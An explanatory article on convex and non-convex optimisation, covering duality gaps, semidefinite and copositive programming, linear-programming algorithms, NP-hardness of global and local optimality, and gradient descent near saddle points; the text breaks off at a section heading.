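minimise e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, over all x and all y > 0.

The problem of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, over y > 0, is convex because both functions are convex there. The constraint forces x = 0, so the optimal value is e⁰ = 1. No point satisfies the constraint strictly, because x²/y is never negative. The Lagrangian is e^(−x) + λx²/y with λ ≥ 0, so it is never negative either. Along the curve y = x³ it equals e^(−x) + λ/x, which approaches 0 as x grows. The dual function is therefore 0 for every λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is 1.

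If the constraint is loosened to x²/y ≤ s for any positive s, however small, x can be as large as we like provided y is large enough, so the optimal value V drops from 1 to 0. This matters in practice because solvers accept points that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. At x = 20 and y = 4 × 10¹⁰, the constraint function is 10⁻⁸ and the objective is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ could return that point and report an optimal value of almost 0.

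Rewriting the constraint as x = 0, which is equivalent and linear, closes the duality gap. With a weight of 1, the Lagrangian becomes e^(−x) + x. Its lowest value is 1, at x = 0, which equals the optimal value of the original problem. Two descriptions of the same feasible set can therefore have different duals.

In a milder failure, the duality gap is zero but no weight gives an exact certificate. For example, the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has optimal value 0. A weight λ > 0 gives the lower bound −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. Proving optimality to within ε therefore requires a weight of at least 1/(4ε). The KKT conditions fail at x = 0 because the gradient of the Lagrangian there is 1 for every λ.

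### Answers too long to write down

*Semidefinite programs* extend linear programs to matrices. The variables are the entries of a symmetric matrix X, the objective and the constraints are linear in those entries, and X must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that zᵀXz ≥ 0 for every list of numbers z. The set of such matrices is convex. For a two-by-two matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, this means a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b².

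With a = x₂, b = x₁ and c = 1, the condition becomes x₂ ≥ x₁². Suppose we chain such conditions, x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁², x₃ ≥ x₂² and so on, and minimise the last variable. With n variables the optimal value is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 41 the problem fits on a page, but the answer has about a trillion binary digits and would fill 137 gigabytes. No method can write out the answer to such problems in time polynomial in the length of the problem, because the number of digits grows exponentially with n.

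Theorists avoid this difficulty by accepting approximate solutions. If the user knows a ball that contains a solution and knows that the feasible set contains a ball of some given size, polynomial-time methods can find a point that is very nearly feasible and very nearly optimal. Semidefinite programs in practice usually meet these conditions and rarely have astronomically large solutions.

### Copositive programming

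A symmetric matrix M is *copositive* if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z whose entries are all zero or more. Positive semidefiniteness is stricter because it requires this for every z. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 0 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere gives zᵀMz = 2z₁z₂. This is never negative when z₁ and z₂ are both zero or more, so the matrix is copositive, but it equals −2 at (1, −1), so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. Any weighted average of two copositive matrices is also copositive, so the set of copositive matrices is convex. Minimising a linear function over this set subject to linear constraints is therefore a convex problem, but it is NP-hard.

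The proof restates an NP-hard problem as a convex problem with one variable. The NP-hard problem is to find the largest group of people in a network such that no two are linked. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0s elsewhere, I the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and J the matrix of all 1s. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus from 1965, the smallest number t for which t(I + A) − J is copositive is the size of the largest unlinked group.

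Suppose that Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, but Ann and Carol do not know each other. The largest group of people who do not know each other is Ann and Carol, so the answer should be 2. The vector z = (1, 0, 1) picks out those two and gives zᵀMz = 2t − 4, which is negative for every t below 2. At t = 2, a general z gives zᵀMz = (z₁ − z₃)² + z₂² + 2z₂(z₁ + z₃), which is never negative when z has no negative entries. So the feasible set is the half-line t ≥ 2.

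The feasible values of t form a half-line, one of the simplest convex sets, even for a network of a thousand people. But unless P = NP, no fast method can tell whether a given t lies in it for every network. Usually feasibility is easy to check and the lower bound is hard to prove. Here the difficulty is reversed, because any unlinked group of k people immediately proves the lower bound t ≥ k, while showing that a value of t is feasible means proving that no unlinked group has more than t people. Researchers therefore often replace the copositive matrices with a smaller set that they can test, usually with semidefinite programs.

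Copositivity has infinitely many constraints, one for each z, but their number isn't what makes it difficult. Boyd and Vandenberghe give an example in which the variables are the powers of lamps, and no ten lamps may use more than half of the total power. With 1,000 lamps, that is about 10²³ linear constraints, one for every group of ten, yet the problem is easy to solve. A program only has to sort the lamps by power and add up the ten largest. If that sum is within the limit, all the constraints hold. Otherwise, the point violates the constraint on those ten lamps.

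### What a linear program costs

The *ellipsoid method*, which dates from the 1970s, needs only such a test. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain an optimum, and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method finds a plane through the centre with all the feasible points on one side and discards the other side. If the centre is feasible, the first-order inequality from the last section rules out the half-space where the objective must be larger. The method then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats. With 100 variables, each step is guaranteed to remove only about half a percent of the volume, so the method is slow, but this guaranteed rate is the same at every step and doesn't depend on the constraints.

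Leonid Khachiyan used this in 1979 to prove that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program has a bounded feasible set, some optimum lies at one of the set's corners. The corners' coordinates are fractions, and the number of digits in the input limits how large their numerators and denominators can be. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, rounding therefore identifies the exact corner. Gil Kalai (2018) would choose this theorem as the most important mathematical explanation for the success of the simplex method, although it concerns a different algorithm.

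The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, is older and far faster in practice. It moves along the edges of the feasible set from corner to corner, and at each corner it calculates weights from the constraints that are tight there. The diet problem has corners at (0, 4), (3, 1) and (6, 0), with costs of 12, 9 and 12. At (0, 4) the tight constraints are iron and x ≥ 0. A weight of 3 on iron matches the price of beans but values bread at 3, when it costs only 2, so the method adds bread and moves to (3, 1). There the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and neither food is valued above its price. The method stops, because these weights certify that (3, 1) is optimal.

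Theorists have built families of problems on which particular versions of the method visit an exponential number of corners, but such problems seldom arise in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation in 2001, which Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes. Small changes to the numbers in these problems usually remove the difficulty, so if the numbers carry a little random error, as real measurements do, the average running time is at most polynomial.

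Narendra Karmarkar introduced interior-point methods for linear programs in 1984, and Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski extended them to convex problems generally by 1994. These methods are fast and are guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Boyd and Vandenberghe estimate that a linear program with n variables and m constraints takes roughly n²m operations, times a modest constant, when m is at least n. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 constraints, n²m is ten billion, and a laptop finishes in seconds. Checking the answer takes much less work, since one pass over the coefficients confirms that the point and the weights are feasible, and one more sum is enough to compare the two values.

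### Two results from November 2026

The number of steps allowed by all these polynomial guarantees grows with the number of digits in the input, as well as with the number of variables and constraints. Theorists call such a bound *weakly polynomial*. By contrast, the school method for solving n linear equations, which eliminates one variable at a time, takes about n³/3 multiplications whether the coefficients have two digits or two hundred, although each multiplication takes longer when the numbers are long. A polynomial method whose number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits is *strongly polynomial*. The mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century includes whether linear programming has such a method. *A Neat Result About the Simplex Algorithm* (2011) reported that none was yet known.

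*A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2024) solved the case in which each constraint involves at most two variables, or each variable appears in at most two constraints. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, February 2026) proved that a short route to the optimum always exists if a method may also cut across the feasible set in certain directions, but the proof doesn't give an algorithm for finding the route.

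On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which settles Smale's ninth problem. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, an internal AI model produced the algorithm, which is deterministic, and the proof checker Lean has verified the paper's key claims. Like solving linear equations, linear programming can in theory now be done in a number of steps that depends only on the dimensions of the problem.

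It changes much less in practice. Faisal remarks that a faster method would matter far beyond pure mathematics, but a strongly polynomial bound does not make a method fast. The exponent in the bound may be large, and solvers usually store each number to about 16 significant digits, so the length of the numbers seldom slowed them down. Nobody would switch to the new algorithm until it outperformed simplex and interior-point codes refined over decades.

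OpenAI's other result, released the same day, concerns the simplex method. The feasible set of a linear program is a shape with flat faces, called a *polytope* if it is bounded. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a polytope with n faces in d dimensions are at most n − d edges apart. For example, a cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos announced a counterexample on 10 May 2010, according to his page *The Hirsch conjecture*. But it exceeded the limit by only about 5%, and any polynomial limit would be enough for the simplex method. The claim that some polynomial in n and d is always a valid limit became known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

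The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI constructed polytopes in which the fewest steps along edges between some corners grows faster than any fixed power of the number of faces. This remains true even if a single step may cross a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge. Any method that walks along the edges from one of those corners to the other must take at least that many steps, whatever rule it uses to choose its path.

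The two results are compatible because a linear programming method doesn't have to follow edges. Interior-point methods, for example, go through the interior of the polytope. In *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, Bárász and Vempala had earlier proposed a method that could be strongly polynomial even if no short path along the edges exists. They proved that it works efficiently on a class of polytopes that includes the known hard cases for the simplex method.

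Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no version restricted to exact corners can run in polynomial time. She expects little practical effect, because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and real simplex codes don't stay on exact corners. For example, they shift the limits in the constraints slightly before starting. Huiberts and her co-authors had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time, so with the conjecture disproved, the shifts have a provable advantage over staying on exact corners.

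## Why can no general method certify the best solution without convexity?

For a convex problem, one tangent or one set of weights gives a lower bound that covers the whole feasible set. Without convexity, no known method always produces a good bound in a reasonable amount of computing time, for two reasons. First, it is a theorem that a method that only evaluates the objective at individual points cannot rule out a better point elsewhere, however fast the computer is. Second, a method that uses the whole formula has all the information but may need an enormous amount of computing to use it, although this limit rests on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP.

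### A well where the method has not looked

Engineers often minimise functions that they can evaluate but whose formulas they cannot inspect, such as the fuel use that a flight simulator reports for a given wing shape. Theorists model this with an *oracle*, which returns the value of the function f at any point the method queries, and they count the queries. They also have to limit how abruptly f can change, because otherwise the value at a single point could be far below the values around it, and no finite number of queries would be sure to find that point. The usual assumption is that f is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that if no variable changes by more than r, the value changes by at most L × r. Suppose also that each of the n variables must lie between 0 and 1, so the feasible set is the unit box.

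Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed the theory of such oracles in the 1970s. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a short proof that the number of questions grows exponentially with n, using a *resisting oracle*, an opponent that makes up the function while the method is running.

1. The opponent cuts the unit box into pⁿ small boxes with sides of length 1/p.
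2. Whatever point the method asks about, the opponent answers 0.
3. The method stops after fewer than pⁿ questions and returns one of the points it asked about. There are more boxes than points, so the inside of at least one box contains none of them.
4. The opponent now reveals the function. It is 0 everywhere except in that empty box, where it falls with slope L from the sides to the centre. The centre is 1/(2p) from the sides, so the well is L/(2p) deep.

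This function is consistent with every answer and never changes faster than L allows. The method has returned a point with value 0, but the optimal value is −L/(2p). If p = ⌊L/(2ε)⌋, which is L/(2ε) rounded down, the well is at least ε deep. So no method can guarantee an error smaller than ε with fewer than ⌊L/(2ε)⌋ⁿ questions.

Choosing the function at the end is valid because a method that makes no random choices would make the same queries on the finished function, get the same answers and return the same point. Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, therefore writes the proof without an opponent, by running the method on the function that is 0 everywhere and then putting the well away from the points it queried.

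The table uses L = 2 and ε = 0.01, so ⌊L/2ε⌋ = 100. The last column, for convex functions, uses another result from Nesterov's lecture. A subgradient method started at the centre of the box gets within ε of the optimal value after about L²R²/ε² steps, where R is the distance from the centre to an optimum, here at most √n/2.

| Variables | Questions needed for a general objective | Time at a billion questions per second | Steps that are enough for a convex objective |
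|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under a microsecond | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | a millisecond | 30,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds | 50,000 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years | 100,000 |

The general method takes less computation with one variable, but it is impractical with ten. The opponent's strategy fails if the function must be convex, because the first-order inequality then turns every answer into a lower bound over the whole box. An answer of "value 0, gradient 0" would prove that 0 is the minimum. Without convexity, the same answer rules out low values only near the queried point. Gradients help the method little because the function is flat everywhere outside the well. Smoothing the rim of the well makes it a little shallower, which changes the constant in the bound but leaves n in the exponent.

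Random choices don't help much either. Suppose the opponent hides the well in a randomly chosen box before the method starts. Until the method hits the well, every answer is 0 and gives no hint of where to look next. With ten variables, a trillion questions find the well with probability at most 10¹² / 10²⁰, or one in a hundred million. The method could also guess a point it never asked about. Lecture slides by Sidford (2020) give a general way to cover this case, which is to find two functions that fit all the answers but have no acceptable solution in common. Here, two functions with wells in different boxes that the method never tried are enough.

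The bound is also the best possible, because a grid search that evaluates f at the centre of each small box achieves it. Every feasible point is within 1/(2p) of some centre, so the lowest value found minus L/(2p) is a certified lower bound on f*. For the two-valley function between −2 and 2, the slope is at most 24.3 in absolute value, so L can be 24.3. With 1,000 centres, each at most 0.002 from the points it represents, the lowest value found is −0.305, so f* is at least −0.354. This is weaker than the bound of −0.3225 from the first section, but it requires only a valid value for L.

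### When the whole formula is known

The hidden-well proof fails if the method can read the formula of the opponent's function, because the formula has to include the centre of the well and so reveals where the minimum is. The algebraic certificate for the two-valley function also came from its formula. To show that a problem can still be hard when its formula is known, theorists rewrite a known NP-hard problem as a minimisation.

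A convenient one is the *partition problem*. Given some stones whose weights a₁, …, aₙ are whole numbers, can anyone divide them into two piles of equal weight? Give each stone a variable xᵢ, with 1 for the left pile and −1 for the right. The piles balance when a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0. Now let the variables take any value at all, and minimise

f(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)².

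No term can be negative. The first n terms are all zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1, and the last is zero only if the piles balance. So f* = 0 if an equal division exists, and f* > 0 otherwise.

For the weights 1, 2 and 3, the point (1, 1, −1) puts 1 and 2 on the left and 3 on the right, and f is 0 there. Since f is never negative, this point is a global optimum, and evaluating f there is enough to certify it.

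Stones weighing 1, 1 and 4 can be divided into two piles in four ways, not counting swaps of the piles, and the piles differ by 6, 4, 4 or 2. None of the divisions balances, so f* is positive. Its value is about 0.509, reached at roughly (1.045, 1.045, −0.571). A quicker argument is that the 4 outweighs the other two stones together. In other lists, an odd total weight rules out an equal division. But nobody knows a quick argument that works for every list, and checking every division of 60 stones would mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁷.

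Approximating f* closely enough would still settle the question. Let A be the total weight, and suppose f(x) = δ² at some point, with δ < 1/(1 + A). Then every xᵢ is within δ of 1 or −1, and the weighted sum is within δ of 0. Rounding each xᵢ to 1 or −1 changes the weighted sum by at most δA, so the rounded sum is at most δ(1 + A) from 0, which is less than 1. The rounded sum is a whole number, so it must be 0, and the stones can be divided equally. Hence f* is either 0 or at least 1/(1 + A)², which is 1/49 for the weights 1, 1 and 4. Any polynomial-time method that always computed f* to within a third of 1/(1 + A)² would solve every partition problem. Because partition is NP-hard, no such method exists unless P = NP.

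The hard lists contain long numbers. With 100 stones that each weigh less than 1,000, a pile has fewer than 100,000 possible weights, and a program can tabulate which of them occur. Nesterov notes that such methods take time roughly proportional to the total weight. When the weights have 100 digits, that total can be enormous, although the list still fits on a few pages.

A non-convex feasible set causes the same difficulty even if the objective is convex. Nesterov uses a similar encoding to show that minimising a convex polynomial of degree four over the surface of a sphere is NP-hard.

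### Proving that no equal division exists

An equal division is a short certificate for a "yes" to the partition question, so the question is in NP. The class *coNP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. Nobody has found short certificates for every "no" to the partition question.

Suppose, though, that every polynomial like f had a short, easily checked certificate for a lower bound close to its optimal value. For a list with no equal division, the certificate would prove that f* is positive, and so that the answer is "no". That would put the partition problem in coNP. Anyone can quickly translate any question in NP into a partition question with the same answer, so a certificate for a "no" to the partition question would also certify a "no" to the original. Every question in NP would therefore be in coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives the reverse,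 so NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists believe is false.

NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm answers every question in NP, and anyone can check a "no" by running it again, so NP = coNP. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP, so it is conceivable that every true lower bound has a short certificate but no fast method can find it. Linear programming seemed to be in this position until 1979, when Khachiyan proved that a fast method exists. Mathematicians had known for decades that weights on the constraints can certify the optimum.

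If NP ≠ coNP, faster computers would not remove the difficulty. For any fixed way of writing and checking proofs, some lists would have no equal division and no reasonably short proof of that. Someone with unlimited computing power could find the global minimum of the polynomial for such a list and be certain of it, yet have no short proof to show a sceptic. Murty writes in *Goals for NLP algorithms?* that non-convex problems have "no good characterizations" for checking whether a local minimum is global. A good characterisation is an older name for a condition that has a short certificate whether it holds or fails.

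### One concave direction is enough

The partition polynomial has degree four, but quadratic objectives can be hard too. A *quadratic program* minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. A quadratic function has the same curvature at every point, determined by its curvatures in n perpendicular directions. Up to a constant factor, these are the *eigenvalues* of the function's matrix. If none of them is negative, the problem is convex, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves it in polynomial time. Sahni showed in 1974 that quadratic programming is NP-hard when all the eigenvalues are negative. Pardalos and Vavasis (1991), in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard*, proved that a single negative eigenvalue is enough to make the problem NP-hard.

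This is surprising, because if we fix the position w along the one concave direction, the rest of the problem is convex. But the number of positions that deserve a look can be enormous. Take the objective y − w², with w between 0 and 1, and use linear constraints to keep y on or above a chain of straight chords of the curve w². The objective is then never negative, and it is 0 only where two chords meet on the curve or at the ends of the chain. One constraint per chord would give 101 separate minima for 100 chords. With extra variables g₁, …, gₘ, the constraints can describe far more chords:

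- gₖ ≤ 2gₖ₋₁ and gₖ ≤ 2 − 2gₖ₋₁ for each k from 1 to m, where g₀ means w
- y ≥ w − g₁/4 − g₂/16 − … − gₘ/4ᵐ

Each new variable doubles the number of chords. With m = 50, just 103 constraints (counting the two limits on w) produce about 10¹⁵ separate minima. These minima all have the value 0, so finding any one of them is enough. Adding tiny terms in the variables gₖ to the objective would make their values differ, and a solver would then have to find the lowest.

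The problem here is hard when we need a very accurate answer. If we cut the range of w into 1,000 equal intervals and replace −w² by its chord in each one, we get 1,000 convex problems. The chord is never above −w², so the lowest of the 1,000 optimal values is a lower bound on f* and is within 0.00000025 of it. With k concave directions, the same approach takes 1,000ᵏ convex problems, so the number of concave directions matters more than the number of variables.

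### No larger family is as easy

Kearfott and Kreinovich prove in *Beyond Convex?* that, unless P = NP, no family of functions larger than the convex ones is easy to minimise if modellers can combine its members as freely as they combine convex functions. This means adding members together, multiplying them by positive constants and replacing variables with linear expressions. If such a family contains all linear functions, at least one curved convex function and at least one non-convex function, then minimising its members over a box is NP-hard, and so is finding the minimum to within any fixed error.

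The proof uses an encoding much like the partition polynomial. For example, suppose the family contains x² and x(1 − x). The subset-sum question from the first section asked whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 add up to 101. To answer it, minimise

x₁(1 − x₁) + … + x₅(1 − x₅) + (14x₁ + 23x₂ + 31x₃ + 47x₄ + 58x₅ − 101)²

with every variable between 0 and 1. Again no term is negative. The total is 0 only if each variable is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to 101, as 23, 31 and 47 do. This doesn't conflict with the easy non-convex problems of earlier sections. The theorem does not cover invex functions, for example, because the sum of two of them may not be invex.

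### Convexity is hard to recognise

It can also be hard to tell whether a function is convex. In 1992 N. Z. Shor asked how hard it is to decide whether a polynomial of degree four is convex. Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010) proved in *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* that this is NP-hard, as it is for every higher even degree. The other degrees are easy. Linear functions are always convex, and polynomials of odd degree three or more never are. A quadratic is convex exactly when its matrix of second derivatives, which is constant, is positive semidefinite.

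From degree four on, the curvature varies from point to point, and a polynomial is convex only if its curvature is non-negative at every point and in every direction. Testing convexity therefore means proving that the curvature never falls below 0, which is itself a global minimisation problem. For example, 2x⁴ + 2y⁴ + x²y² is convex, but 2x⁴ + 2y⁴ − x²y² is not, because along the line x = 1 it equals 2 − y² + 2y⁴, which curves downward at y = 0. The general proof that testing convexity is NP-hard replaces x²y² with an expression b that is quadratic in each of two groups of variables, and adds large enough fourth-degree terms. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the sum is convex exactly when b is never negative. Deciding whether b is ever negative is NP-hard, and one proof of this uses the theorem of Motzkin and Straus from the last section.

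Unlike the partition problem, this problem remains hard when all the coefficients are small. For polynomials of even degree 4 or higher, strict convexity, strong convexity and quasiconvexity are also NP-hard to recognise. A user might therefore reach the global minimum of a convex polynomial by gradient descent but have no way to confirm that the polynomial is convex, and so no proof that the minimum is global.

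*Sum-of-squares convexity* is stricter than convexity but easier to test. It requires the curvature, written as a polynomial in the point and the direction, to be a sum of squares, which a single semidefinite program can check. Every polynomial that passes is convex, but some convex polynomials fail. According to MIT News, Ahmadi said that convex polynomials that fail are hard to find with fewer than five or six variables. Even convex problems can be hard to solve, as copositive programming showed.

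### The position in December 2026

The hardness results after the hidden well all say that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, and P versus NP is open. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the November proof does not settle it, because it covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications, which may be much weaker than ordinary programs. The hidden-well bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Even if P = NP, a method that can only evaluate the function would still need 10²⁰ evaluations in the ten-variable example.

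P ≠ NP would also not imply that these problems take exponential time, because some running times grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. To reach that stronger conclusion, theorists assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₈ is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

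The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Both come with proofs written for the checker Lean. John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a simpler, self-contained 18-page proof. The number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm is 2 to a power that grows only slightly more slowly than n. The hypothesis can therefore no longer be used to show that 3-SAT needs exponential time, or that the many problems whose hardness theorists had derived from it do. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those derived results may still be true, but they now need other arguments.

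None of this helps anyone solve a problem in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm only starts to do anything cleverer than trying every combination at about 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use for such problems.

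For the partition problem, the refutation changes nothing, even in theory. Translating 100 stones with weights of 100 binary digits into 3-SAT takes thousands of variables, because the translation has to describe the additions digit by digit. A method slightly faster than 2^10,000 steps is useless when a simpler one takes about 2^50. The simpler method splits the stones into two halves, lists the 2^50 differences each half can produce, sorts both lists and looks for a pair that cancels. Ye and Li (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, reduced the number of steps from 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.499999n), which at n = 100 would save less than one step in 10,000, even without extra overhead. The best known methods for partition are therefore exponential, but nobody has proved that better ones are impossible.

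The refutation also raises the question of whether P ≠ NP could be refuted in the same way. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains Bill Gasarch's notes from two years earlier on why he believed several such conjectures. His main reason for believing P ≠ NP was that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for everything in NP. He had no comparable reason for the conjecture about 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The difficulty of only 15 to 20 problems was known to depend on that conjecture. Gasarch did not consider his argument for P ≠ NP a proof.

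## Can a non-convex method at least guarantee a local optimum?

No efficient method can certify a global optimum for every non-convex problem, so people who solve such problems usually settle for a local one. Even a local optimum can't be guaranteed in general. Gradient descent has a guarantee that doesn't require convexity, but it is only that the method will reach a point where the gradient is small.

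### What gradient descent guarantees

Suppose that f has no constraints, that f* is finite, and that the gradient cannot change too abruptly: between two points at distance r, it changes by a vector of length at most Lr. (In the last section L limited changes in f itself.) Then the graph can rise above its tangent no faster than a parabola does:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

For a convex function the tangent is a lower bound. This is an upper bound, and it holds whether or not f is convex. Now take one step of gradient descent with step size 1/L, so that y = x − ∇f(x)/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last one ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which leaves

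f(y) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

Every step therefore lowers f by an amount that depends on the gradient, and f can't fall by more than f(x₀) − f* in total, where x₀ is the starting point. Adding up T steps, the squared gradient lengths sum to at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*). The smallest of them is no larger than their average, so

smallest ‖∇f‖² in T steps ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T.

It takes at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps to reach a gradient of length ε or less. With L = 10 and a starting value 1 above the optimal value, that is 2,000 steps for ε = 0.1 and 200,000 for ε = 0.01. The bound does not depend on the number of variables, a fact that Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) call "of major importance" in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*. The global search, by contrast, needed 10²⁰ evaluations for ten variables.

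The user doesn't need to know f*, because any lower bound on f will do. If f is a model's error, which is never negative, 0 works. The user doesn't need to know L either, because they can try a step size s and halve it until f falls by at least s‖∇f(x)‖²/2, which must happen by the time s drops below 1/L. Checking the result takes one evaluation of the gradient.

A point with a small gradient may not be near a stationary point. The function eˣ has no stationary points, yet its slope at x = −10 is less than 0.00005. Even if there is a stationary point nearby, it may be a spurious minimum, like the one in the two-valley function, or it may not be a local optimum at all.

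### Saddle points

A *saddle point* is a stationary point from which f rises in some directions and falls in others. The function x² + (y² − 1)² has one at (0, 0), where the curvature is 2 along x and −4 along y. Its value there is 1, while the two global minima, (0, 1) and (0, −1), have value 0.

Gradient descent from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1 goes straight to the saddle, because the slope along y is exactly zero the whole way. If it starts from (1, 10⁻¹⁰) instead, each step near the saddle multiplies y by about 1.4, and after about 70 steps the run is close to (0, 1). But stopping as soon as the gradient was shorter than 0.001 would have ended this run after 35 steps, right next to the saddle.

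Gradient descent ends at the saddle only if it starts with y exactly 0, which almost never happens with a random start. More generally, if gradient descent converges from a random start, it converges with probability one to a point with no direction of negative curvature. This theorem doesn't limit how long that takes, and *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points (2017)* gives functions on which the time grows exponentially with the number of variables. On these functions, gradient descent passes one saddle after another. While it is slowly leaving one saddle, the small displacement it needs to leave the next keeps shrinking, so each escape takes several times as long as the one before.

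Adding noise cures this. The method that Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed is called *perturbed gradient descent*, and it works as follows:

1. Take ordinary gradient steps while the gradient is large.
2. When the gradient becomes small, move to a random point in a tiny ball around the current one, and continue with ordinary steps.
3. If f has fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, the point was a saddle and the run has escaped, so carry on.
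4. If not, return the point from before the random move.

The starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form a thin band, like the points very close to the line y = 0 in the example, so a random move is unlikely to land in it. The proof also assumes that the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. With high probability, the method then returns a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√(ρε). Such a point is called an *ε-second-order stationary point*.

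The number of steps is again proportional to 1/ε², times a factor that grows with the number of variables d only as (log d)⁴. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 36,000 for a million variables. The bound from an earlier analysis of noisy gradient descent was at least d⁴ steps, which is 10²⁴ for a million variables. When each gradient is estimated from random samples, as in most machine learning, Jin and colleagues prove a similar result with about 1/ε⁴ steps.

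If every saddle has a direction of strictly negative curvature, the points with zero gradient and no negative curvature are exactly the local optima. Otherwise, a method that searches for such points may return one that is not a local optimum. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example −x³. Its slope and curvature are both zero at x = 0, so 0 counts as a second-order stationary point for every tolerance ε, but it is not a local minimum because the function decreases to the right of 0.

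### Checking whether a point is a local optimum

In one variable, higher derivatives usually settle such cases, but with many variables no known method always does so quickly. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard, even for a quadratic function with linear constraints.

The argument uses copositive matrices, the matrices M for which zᵀMz ≥ 0 whenever no entry of z is negative. The problem is to minimise zᵀMz over all z ≥ 0, and the value at the origin is 0. If some z ≥ 0 gives a negative value, then tz gives t² times that value for any t > 0, so there are better points arbitrarily close to the origin. If no z ≥ 0 gives a negative value, the origin is a global optimum. The origin is therefore a local optimum exactly when M is copositive, and testing whether a matrix is copositive is NP-hard.

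For the network of Ann, Bob and Carol, the matrix t(I + A) − J is copositive only when t ≥ 2. At t = 1.9, the quadratic form equals −0.2 at (1, 0, 1) and −0.0000002 at (0.001, 0, 0.001), so the origin is not a local optimum. Ahmadi and Hall (2017) give this version of the proof in *ORF 523 Lecture 14*. Murty and Kabadi's original proof started from the subset-sum problem, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits. The network proof shows that checking local optimality is hard even when all the coefficients are small.

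Replacing each zᵢ by xᵢ² removes the constraints and produces a polynomial of degree four. Its gradient and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the usual tests cannot determine whether the origin is a local optimum. If the curvature at a stationary point is positive in every direction, however, the point is a local optimum, and this condition is easy to check.

### Finding a local optimum

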